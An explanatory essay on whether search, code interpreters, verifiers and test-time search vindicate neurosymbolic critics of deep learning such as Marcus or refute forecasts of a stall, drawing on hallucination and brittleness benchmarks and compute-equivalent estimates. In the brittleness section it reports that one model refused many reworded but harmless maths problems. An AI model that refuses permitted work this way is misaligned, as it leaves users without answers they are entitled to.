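# Retrieval, tools and verification as workarounds for the unsolved weaknesses of deep learning

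## Language models, their two persistent weaknesses and the aids added to them

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. These models are built by deep learning, which fits many-layered networks to huge numbers of examples instead of using hand-written rules. Two weaknesses have persisted as the models improved. They produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and they can fail on a kind of problem they normally solve if it is reworded. Developers have reduced both weaknesses through better training. They have also worked around them by connecting the models to search engines, interpreters that run computer programs, answer checkers, and programs that generate many attempts and choose among them.

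### How a model produces an answer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for non-specialists. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers using a large set of learned multipliers called weights. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with smaller shares for thousands of others. A sampling rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the network produces an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length.

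In symbols, the model treats the probability of a text as a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and the network computes one factor at a time. To set the network's weights during training, developers run it over trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty for a token rated at 0.1% is about ten times the penalty for one rated at 50%. Developers then shift the weights slightly to lower the penalty. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the same weights with worked examples and rewards. The weights no longer change when a user asks a question.

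This loop neither looks up facts nor checks them. What the network absorbed about France or ferry timetables is spread across its weights, with no source attached and no record that a program could open. The same arithmetic produces both correct and invented capital cities, and the method, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran write in *Large Language Models* (2026), "is not equipped with any rigorous logical or inferential constraints". The probabilities may still carry some information about truth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point to evidence that models fresh from the first stage of training are often well calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 70% are right about 70% of the time. But the loop does not act on that information by itself. Post-training can make "I don't know" a more likely continuation in doubtful cases, though the loop still produces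 it in the same way as any other continuation.

The knowledge in the fixed weights also stops at a certain date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, had a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, so its training gave it no direct information about later events.

### Hallucination and brittleness

A hallucination is a confident statement supported neither by what the model learned nor by the documents it was given. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

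Birthdays are hard for a language model because they can't be worked out from other facts, and the training text may contain a stranger's birthday once or never. A spelling rule is easier because it shows up in millions of sentences, so a network can pick up the pattern. The same paper argues mathematically that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after the first stage of training. Consistent with this, *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from concepts that do not exist, reviews earlier findings that models are more likely to fabricate something about concepts that are rarer in the training data. Developers who tune for high scores also end up rewarding guesses, because most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

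Definitions of hallucination vary. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood, and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions. The narrower sense given above excludes mistakes a model makes by faithfully repeating a false document, which become important once models are given documents to use.

A model's reasoning is brittle if it fails on a problem when the size, wording or details change but the method of solution stays the same. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, without changing the mathematics. One alteration puts "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers, so "least prime number" becomes "not not least not not prime number". Others reverse the order of the words or write the problem along a zigzag,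 with the decoding rule stated in plain English. Among five models with publicly downloadable weights, accuracy fell by up to 54% on average across the alterations. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly stayed accurate, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that strong models can still be brittle. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by roughly 2%, and GPT-5 lost more than Claude across all the alterations combined. Different setups may help explain why these results differ from those of Golikov and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.4 at its highest setting for reasoning before it answers. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its lowest setting and, on the multiple-choice tests, asked only for the letter of the answer. The alterations also differed, so the comparison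 is not clean, but it suggests that how brittle a strong model looks depends a good deal on how much it writes before answering.

### One question, four aids

The external aids are easiest to tell apart when they are applied to the same question. Suppose somebody asks in the spring of 2026, "By what percentage did passenger traffic at our ferry port grow from 2024 to 2025, and if it keeps growing at that rate, in which year will it first pass two million?" In this invented example, the port's operator has published totals of 1.25 million passengers for 2024 and 1.40 million for 2025. Traffic therefore grew by 12%. At that rate, it will reach 1.97 million in 2028 and first pass two million in 2029, with 2.20 million passengers.

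The question goes first to the bare model, the trained network answering alone, which here is GPT-5. Its training data ended before either annual total existed, so the best possible answer is that it lacks the figures. A worse but quite possible answer is that traffic rose from 1.31 to 1.38 million, an increase of 5.3%, and will pass two million in 2033. The arithmetic in that answer is correct, but the traffic totals have no source, and the wording doesn't indicate this.

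Retrieval finds documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. In the classic design, which Mishra, Niroula and colleagues describe in *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, software turns the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. In newer designs the model itself issues the search queries, reads the results and may search again. Either way, the operator's two totals are now in the input, and the most likely continuation uses them. The model still produces the answer through the same loop, so if the search fetches a page with last year's totals, the answer will probably be based on the wrong years. Mishra and colleagues also note that models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

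Even with the right totals, a bare model does the calculation by predicting digits. With code execution, the model instead writes a short program that divides 1.40 by 1.25 and multiplies repeatedly until the total exceeds two million. A computer runs the program, and the output (12%, 2029) goes back into the model's input. The computer does symbol manipulation, which means processing by explicit rules over variables, as in algebra, logic and ordinary software. A rule such as x = y + 2 gives the right x for every y, including values nobody has tried. The computer cannot supply the right program, however. If the model writes one that adds 150,000 passengers each year instead of 12%, the total only reaches exactly two million in 2029, so the computer will run it correctly and return 2030, a year too late.

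A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. For the ferry question, it could compute the traffic in the proposed year and the year before, and accept the answer only if the proposed year's traffic exceeds two million and the previous year's does not. This verifier rejects 2028 and 2030 and accepts 2029. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and this one is sound as long as the two published totals are correct. If the totals are from the wrong port, it will accept a wrong year. Other verifiers are less reliable even with correct data. For example, a second language model that grades the first one's work can make its own errors.

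The last aid, test-time search, produces many full or partial attempts when the question is asked, then selects or combines them. Because sampling is random, twenty runs may give several different years, and the search program keeps one that the verifier accepts. Without a verifier, the program can take the most common answer, which works if the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one. Neither way of selecting helps if no attempt is right. Search is excessive for a question about ferries but worthwhile for problems such as mathematical proofs and larger programs, where a correct answer is rare among the attempts but fairly easy to recognise.

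Developers call the software that holds these parts together a harness or scaffold. It supplies the tools, manages the memory and runs the model's loop of actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Claims that "AI" can or cannot do something are often ambiguous between the two, and much of the argument over deep learning depends on which one a speaker has in mind.

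The opposite extreme from the bare model is a system with no language model at all. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build one that never hallucinates from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, provided it says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be nearly useless, since it could handle only a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums. It could not answer the ferry question as a person would phrase it. To do that, a system has to turn loose English into a search query and a program, and at present the language model does that part.

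### Checks during training, and long reasoning

All four aids work while the model is in use. Developers also use automatic checkers earlier, in training on verifiable rewards, a form of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check of the model's answer determines its reward. For example, a developer could write thousands of growth problems with the figures included, have a program compute the right answers, and reward the model for matching them. The rewards change the model's weights, so it still does such sums better than before when the checking program is removed.

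Unlike a verifier used in training, a verifier used when the model answers questions blocks bad answers without changing the weights, so the benefit is lost if the verifier is removed. The ferry question also shows a limit of training, because practice on growth problems cannot teach a model the 2025 total if its weights were fixed before 2025. The two sides of the dispute disagree about whether a model trained against a symbolic checker and then used without one counts as deep learning succeeding alone.

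Reasoning models are a separate development from tools, though readers easily confuse the two. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before the final answer. Kalai and colleagues compare how two models counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 returned "2" or "3" in ten trials. One difficulty is that the network receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably arrived at one. It used no dictionary or program; the network just had more tokens to work with. A reasoning model without tools is therefore still a bare model. This is true even when its chain of thought tries one approach, abandons it and tries another, as long as no outside program runs the search.

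On the ferry question, a reasoning model could multiply by 1.12 line by line and probably reach 2029 if somebody gave it the totals, but it could not find them itself. An older model with no chain of thought, but with a search engine and an interpreter, might be able to find the totals and do the calculation. Commercial products now commonly combine long reasoning with tools, so a published score can't be used to judge the network unless it comes with a note of which were switched on.

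### What the dispute is about

Between 2018 and 2023, several critics argued that deep learning was nearing its limits and would need symbolic methods to progress further. In the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus (2022) wrote that larger models were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy, and called for hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Rapid improvement followed. By 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, although false statements and basic errors persisted. The report also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Many of the improved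 systems had other components attached during training or use. The critics can cite these components as support for their view, while their opponents can cite the progress itself. Others can object that neither observation shows how much the components contributed. Marcus already counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it ran a symbolic tree search alongside its neural networks. Much of the remaining dispute is over whether a language model that calls a search engine and an interpreter is also a hybrid.

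## The case that the aids confirm the sceptics' call for hybrid systems

The sceptics' argument predates large language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, based it on experiments he ran in 1997 on small neural networks. He argued that learning from examples works well for cases close to those examples, while following a rule also works for cases unlike any of them. If this difference holds for large models too, they will need a rule-based system alongside them, and the interpreters and checkers that developers have since attached look like the sort of thing Marcus was asking for.

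### Interpolation and extrapolation

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes the 1997 experiment, which trained three-layer networks to return the number they were given, f(x) = x. The numbers were in binary, with a separate input and output node for each digit, and all the training numbers were even. The networks learned these and also got some unfamiliar even numbers right, but they failed on every odd number. For example, one network returned 14 when given 15.

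In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1, so 14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111. During training, the output node for the last digit only ever had to produce a 0, and it kept producing 0 afterwards. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) reports that adding hidden layers or nodes made no difference. A person who sees that 0010 gives 0010 and 1000 gives 1000 assumes that the last digit works like the others.

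Marcus calls filling the gaps among the training examples interpolation, and going beyond them extrapolation. Algebra makes extrapolation easy, and his example in the Nautilus essay of March 2022 is x = y + 2. The variables x and y can stand for any number, and addition is an operation that works on whatever values they hold. A binding ties a variable to a value for one calculation, so binding y to 12 gives x = 14. Because addition is defined for every number, the equation works for other values of y without any practice.

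Rules also have a gap, because they don't explain how a system could learn them. Marcus's cautionary example is CYC, a project that Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form. It took thousands of person-years, and Marcus reports that most people who know of it consider it a failure. The sceptics therefore call for a hybrid, in which networks do the learning and symbols extend the results to new cases.

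It's less clear how far the 1997 result applies to language models. Marcus acknowledges that how well a network generalises depends heavily on how the experimenter encodes the problem. He also grants that convolution, a design that reuses the same connections across an image, solves one class of such problems. A language model reuses its weights at every position in a text, so it has no exact counterpart to an output node trained only on zeros. The experiment illustrates the failure Marcus expected, but only tests on large models can show whether they share it. In 2020 he reported some informal tests of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, the model continued that there were now seventeen.

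### Four reasons for a hybrid

The March 2022 essay gave four reasons for combining the two approaches:

1. Much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form. Making a network relearn all of it from scratch would be a needless burden.
2. Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic, even though arithmetic is very orderly. A hybrid might be more powerful than either part.
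3. Symbols were better at many basic computing jobs, such as exact calculation, representing parts and wholes, and querying large databases. They also suited formal verification, in which engineers prove that a chip or program meets its specification.
4. Networks are black boxes, so people often can't tell why one gave a wrong answer or what to do about it. Hybrids could connect their learning ability to symbols with an explicit meaning.

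The first three correspond fairly well to retrieval, code execution and the verifiers that check formal proofs. The aids have done less to fulfil the hope of opening the black box. A log can record which program a model wrote, but not why the network wrote that program instead of a better one.

Marcus's newest evidence at the time was the NetHack Challenge of 2021, in which programs played a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A purely symbolic entry beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. The result supported his view that networks struggle with novelty, but it wasn't evidence for hybrids, because the winner contained no neural network. AlphaGo was better evidence for them, since deep learning alone played weaker Go than deep learning combined with tree search.

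Leading researchers rejected the call for hybrid systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". It also quotes Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Their opposition helps the sceptics' case in one respect, because the sceptics would have earned little credit for recommending something that everyone already accepted.

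### The claim of vindication in July 2025

Three years later, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued on his own site that the industry had adopted his approach without admitting it. His main example was Code Interpreter, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and which lets a language model call Python. Hinton had said in 2018 that recent progress did not come "from people putting programs inside", and Marcus replied that OpenAI was now doing exactly that. He also quoted the machine-learning researcher François Chollet as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic under accepted definitions.

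Marcus was most impressed by a graph from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, with and without tools. The scores without tools levelled off far below the maximum as computation increased, and Marcus concluded that scaling alone was bringing diminishing returns. The scores with tools were much higher, and he credited symbolic tools with the improvement.

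The graph supports the conclusion about tools better than the one about scaling. Marcus concedes that the units on the horizontal axis were unclear, so the apparent plateau may only reflect how xAI drew the axis. Later models could also score above a plateau seen on one exam in mid-2025. The gap between the scores with and without tools is more direct evidence, although a single score "with tools" can't separate the contribution of an interpreter from that of any other tool in use. The difference matters because an interpreter manipulates symbols in Marcus's strict sense, while a search engine mostly supplies text for the network to read.

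Marcus found a clearer case in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255, but one short rule generates the moves for any number of discs. Researchers at Apple had models solve the puzzle without writing code, and the models failed at around eight discs. Another group let models such as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, use code and got much better results. Marcus saw this as the weakness he had described since the 1990s: the models could not reliably apply an algorithm, but a symbolic tool could. He has since made the same claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*.

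### Kambhampati on guesses and guarantees

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in automated planning, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models can propose plans but cannot certify that the plans work. He calls what they do approximate retrieval, meaning that they rebuild something plausible from patterns in their training text instead of working out a solution.

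His group tested this on Blocks World, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans 30% of the time, which was better than earlier models. To find out whether it was planning or drawing on familiar text, the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the structure of the problems the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply. Ordinary planning programs are unaffected by this change because they don't use the meanings of the names.

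Kambhampati doubts that a model can improve its plans by checking them itself. For many problems, checking an answer takes less computation than finding one, so a model might judge plans better than it writes them. But he argues that this advantage only helps a system that actually computes the check, and that a model may guess at the verdict just as it guessed at the plan. In two studies from his laboratory, self-checking made results worse because the models accepted bad plans and rejected good ones. Human helpers create a different problem, because someone who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the model reaches it may be doing the reasoning without realising it.

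Kambhampati therefore wants a sound external verifier to certify the final plan, an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo. The 30% figure is for GPT-4, which predates reasoning models, so it may not apply to them. But his point about guarantees would hold even if a model's plans were right 99% of the time, because a user would still need some way to find the 1% that were wrong. His thesis is therefore compatible with enormous progress by bare models, and gives little support to the idea that they were about to stall.

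### D'Avila Garcez on the accumulation of errors

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a long-standing neurosymbolic AI researcher, bases his case on reliability. He argues in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that small errors build up when a model repeatedly feeds its output back into its input. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each step of an argument is right 99% of the time, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. The chance of getting all 100 steps of a 100-step argument right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

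Symbolic rules don't degrade in this way. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then D follows from A with certainty, and the same holds for a chain of any length. D'Avila Garcez gives the example of a network that learns to judge which of two towers of blocks is taller. If researchers can extract the general rule that when X is greater than Y and Y is greater than Z, X is greater than Z, they can apply it to towers of any height, and also to numbers. He proposes a cycle in which developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason with them, and then train the results back into a smaller network.

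Making each step more reliable is an alternative to using symbols. In the simplified calculation, if each step were right 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly would rise to about 90%. A model that noticed its own mistakes could do better still. Symbols also only prevent new errors during the reasoning. If the extracted rule misdescribes what the network learned, or the network learned something false, flawless logic will not correct the mistake. D'Avila Garcez accepts that extracting knowledge is the main bottleneck, and calls it "a daunting task, if not impossible" for networks as large as language models. His remedy is therefore still largely untested on such models.

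### The argument as four premises

Put together, the case for vindication runs as follows:

1. The sceptics predicted the weaknesses of deep learning and explained why they would occur.
2. The weaknesses persisted as the networks grew.
3. Developers adopted the remedy that the sceptics had prescribed.
4. That remedy produced the gain in capability.

The prediction is easiest to document for brittleness. In 2018, Marcus cited a study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering models from 75% to 36%. He traced such failures to poor extrapolation. For hallucination, he points to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, where he warned that networks without separate, database-like records for individuals would overgeneralise. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute hallucination to facts that appear only once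 in the training text and to tests that reward guessing. The sceptics therefore need evidence of what causes the errors, as well as evidence that they occur.

To show that the weaknesses persisted, the sceptics need results from successive models, run without aids on the same tests. Marcus noted in 2025 that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1, and Brittlebench found that rewording prompts still lowered strong models' performance in 2026. Neither finding settles whether the weaknesses are permanent or slowly shrinking. If the error rate halved with every generation, the weakness would persist in a sense, but this would not suggest a built-in limit.

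Whether developers adopted the hybrid systems that the sceptics called for depends on what counts as a hybrid, and some sceptics have stricter standards than others. Chollet's definition, which Marcus accepts, covers any language model that calls an interpreter. D'Avila Garcez agrees that a model becomes part of a neurosymbolic system when a computer executes code it writes, but he regards extra computation at the time of use as only a step in that direction. Kambhampati requires a sound verifier, which many systems with an interpreter lack. Choosing between these standards requires examining which part of a system does the reasoning.

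The claim about where the gain comes from needs the most evidence. The best test is to run the same model on the same problems with and without the aid, then compare the difference with the improvement from one generation of unaided models to the next. Training on verifiable rewards complicates this comparison, because a symbolic checker may have helped train a network that later works without it.

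Even if all four premises hold, they show only that symbolic aids are useful, whereas Marcus claimed in 2020 that robust AI must have the machinery of symbol manipulation. People do sums better with a calculator, but that doesn't prove they could never learn to do them without one. Marcus also said that a successful network with no components corresponding to symbol manipulation would count against him. If the network did have such components, he would count it as a victory for both sides. This test is fair in principle but hard to carry out, because researchers would have to work out what a very large network is doing internally.

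### Whether the sceptics have changed their position

Some readers of the 2025 essay accused Marcus of retreating. They said he had spent years calling language models the wrong approach, and now claimed victory because the models could run Python. His 2018 paper answers part of the charge. In it he wrote, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning", and described it "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". He also suggested that the right move might be to integrate deep learning with symbolic systems.

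The paper doesn't describe today's products, however. It presents hybrids as one of four directions worth exploring, and its examples include networks with computer-like operations built in. It also proposes that deep learning handle perception while symbols handle inference and abstraction. When a language model writes a program to solve a problem, the network chooses the method and the interpreter carries it out. Marcus can fairly say he wanted both parts, but the network does more of the work than he proposed in 2018.

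Marcus has also said consistently that a hybrid would be only a starting point. In 2020 he called hybrids "surely not sufficient" and said that robust AI would also need large stores of abstract knowledge, better reasoning, and internal models of the world that it could update as events unfolded. He repeats the warning in the 2025 essay, where he doubts that adding an interpreter to a language model is the right design and suggests that keeping language models at the core may be a mistake. He notes that the network still writes the code, so the code can be wrong when a problem differs too much from familiar examples.

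## The case that the aids refute the forecasts of a stall

The sceptics wanted hybrids partly because they thought deep learning was nearing its limits. Their opponents have two answers, which people often conflate. One is that progress hasn't stalled if AI systems keep improving by any route. The other is that the network accounts for most of the improvement, because it decides what to look up, what program to write and when to stop, while the software around it is fairly ordinary. These answers are hard to combine, because the first holds however much the aids contribute and the second holds only if they contribute little.

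### Counting the whole system

A port manager who asks the ferry question wants the right year, and doesn't care whether a network or an interpreter did the multiplication. If a stall forecast is about what AI will be able to do, the gains from search engines, interpreters and repeated attempts all count against it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on this idea in June 2024. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he attributed progress to more computing power, more efficient training and "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He compared early language models to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Writing out the steps on a scratchpad would help that person a great deal, and it helps models too. He also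 counted tools as unhobbling, asking readers to imagine people without calculators or computers.

His best evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's tests of multi-step tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% before post-training and 20% in the version OpenAI released. By mid-2024 it scored nearly 40%, with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. The base model was the same throughout, so the rise did not come from a larger network. But the figures are weak evidence about tools in particular, because the first jump came from post-training alone and the second combined more post-training with external aids.

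Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from letting models work for longer. He cited a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which using about 16 times more computation during play helped as much as using 10 times more during training. If something similar held for language models, using 10,000 times more computation per question might improve them by roughly as much as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He wrote this before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so the essay is now useful mainly as a record of what one optimist expected. He acknowledged that progress could stall if training data ran out, and that unhobbling might produce only expert chatbots.

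The sceptics can object to the word "unhobbling", because it implies that the network had the ability all along. That is a reasonable assumption when the aid is a scratchpad, since the network still carries out every step. But a calculator does the multiplication for the network. If a system needs the calculator to get the right answer, the calculator is part of that system, and the improvement doesn't show that the network could have managed without it.

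### Measuring an aid in training compute

To compare aids with larger networks, researchers need a common unit. Five extra points on a maths exam may be worth more or less than five on a trivia quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have produced it. The calculation has four steps:

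1. Train a model efficiently with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the aid.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same C when it has the aid.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train an unaided model that reaches the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their example of Toolformer shows how this works. Toolformer was a fairly small language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. Training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, against 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which had no tools. Toolformer nevertheless beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. The ratio is

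3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21,

so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20. It is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, instead of just matching it. On translation, however, Toolformer showed no significant gain, even though it had a translator. It was also based on GPT-J, a model from a different family, so part of the apparent gain may come from differences in training.

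The survey covered many techniques, including some that change only the prompt or the weights. These are its estimates for five external aids, with chain of thought for comparison:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Over 20 on three kinds of test, none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
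| Web browser for GPT-3 | About 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval added to a trained model | 43 on one text-prediction test, almost none on two other tests | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Learned verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
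| Chain of thought, with no external aid | About 9 on some tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 |

The last column matters because a developer pays for training once but for every answer separately. A verifier that multiplies the cost of an answer by 200 might be worth it for a difficult proof but too expensive for a free chatbot.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and warned that inventors may have picked tests that favor their methods. A gain of 20 also doesn't make an aid as useful overall as 20 times more training, because more training tends to help with almost everything, whereas a calculator, for example, helps only with sums.

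The measured gain can become very large when extra training does little to raise a score. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, a small GPT-3 model improved more from web browsing and choosing the best of several answers than from being scaled up to full size. The full-size model had taken 220 times more computation to train, so the gain was put at over 220. If the full-size model was barely more truthful than the small one, even a modest improvement would have produced that figure. Very large gains may therefore support the sceptics, because they can mean that an aid achieved what extra training could not.

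The numbers describe models from around 2020 to 2023, and Davidson and colleagues said it was unclear how the gains would change as models grew. They found smaller gains from chain of thought in somewhat newer models. Still, the survey shows that a forecaster of that period who counted only training compute would have missed a large and often cheap source of improvement.

### What the network contributes

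Large gains from tools are a problem for the view that the network does the hard part. Its defenders usually reply that programmers had interpreters and search engines for decades before any model could make much use of them. Davidson and colleagues noted that many of the techniques they surveyed become effective only once models are large enough. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, made a similar point about thinking time in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He thought that training GPT-2 to reason at length would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon wouldn't get good at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years.

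A 2023 experiment by Marcus and Doug Lenat, both supporters of symbolic AI, is further evidence of this. According to Scientific American, they asked GPT-3 to translate an English sentence into the logical language of Lenat's Cyc project. The sentence was a question about whether somebody had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's output looked right at first and amazed the Cyc team, but it contained crucial errors, including one that made the date the thing touching the object. Cyc's reasoning engine had existed for years, but GPT-3 couldn't reliably write statements for it to use.

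This shows that a capable network is necessary, but the tool may be necessary too. Suppose a network alone solves 20 problems out of 100, an interpreter alone solves none, and the two together solve 80. The network's defenders can rightly say that the interpreter was useless without a good enough model, and the sceptics can rightly say that the network needed the interpreter to solve the additional 60. There is no obvious way to divide the credit for those 60. Calling the interpreter ordinary software doesn't settle the question, because Marcus's complaint was that networks struggle with things ordinary software does easily.

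### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for letting networks learn instead of building in human expertise is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, before today's tool-using models. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that when researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, it helps at first and then stops helping. Eventually a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, for example, statistical methods that relied more on computation beat entries that had built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

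Sutton credited search as well as learning in the essay, though people often cite it as an argument for ever-larger networks. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 won through massive search over possible moves, and Sutton noted that learning played no big role. He concluded that search and learning both seem to keep improving however much computing power they get. The sceptics can fairly claim the part about search. Scientific American gives the example of Stockfish, the best chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

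Sutton objected to building in what people have already discovered. Generating thousands of attempts and checking them with a verifier fits his advice, because more computation allows more attempts. A general-purpose interpreter seems compatible with it too, since Python has no built-in knowledge of a subject such as ferry traffic, though Sutton doesn't discuss tools in the essay and remains opposed to adding hand-crafted symbolic parts. Among today's aids, his objection applies most clearly to a harness that makes a model follow fixed steps, such as planning, then researching, then drafting, because its programmer thinks the work should be done that way.

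### Can a network learn to manipulate symbols?

Later in 2022, Jacob Browning, a researcher in the philosophy of AI at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in the magazine Noema to Marcus's essay. They agreed with him that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. But they thought a network could learn to do this from examples, much as children learn to carry digits in long multiplication, without a built-in symbolic module.

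They had two main objections to such a module. Training works by following a slope towards a lower penalty, so it can't pass through a strict rule, whose output either stays the same or jumps. They also feared that forcing all reasoning through the module would create a bottleneck and exclude solutions that programmers hadn't thought of.

Browning and LeCun argued against a stall mainly from history. Critics had pointed to the limits of early networks in the 1960s, then to the difficulty of training them, then to shortages of data and computing power, and then to the need for hand-labelled examples. Researchers had overcome each of these, so Browning and LeCun advised readers "not to mistake hurdles for walls". Past success doesn't guarantee that researchers will overcome the next obstacle. Browning and LeCun conceded that models were still unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness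 chasing a squirrel, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They also denied that scaling alone would produce human-like intelligence.

Browning and LeCun were arguing against a different kind of hybrid from the one that became common. Attaching an interpreter to a language model largely avoids both of their objections. The model calls the interpreter when it is useful and can do the rest of its reasoning without it. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward the model for a correct final answer, which doesn't require a gradient through the interpreter.

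Their positive claim is harder to confirm when models use tools. A model that sends a calculation to Python has learned to use a symbolic system, but may not have learned to do the calculation itself. Evidence that it has must come from models running without tools, and the two sides may interpret even that evidence differently. Browning and LeCun allow that symbolic reasoning could come in degrees, and say Marcus treats it as all-or-nothing. If a model solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs but failed with eight, one side would see a partly developed skill and the other would conclude that the model never had the rule.

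### The prediction that harnesses will shrink

If the network does the hard part, better networks should need less help, as several researchers at AI laboratories now predict. In 2025 Brown said that "the ideal harness is no harness". He called harnesses a crutch and thought that much of what developers were building would "eventually be washed away by scale". Before reasoning models existed, engineers had combined many calls to models such as GPT-4o to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models could do the same work when given just the question, and Brown thought that adding the older multi-call systems often made their results worse.

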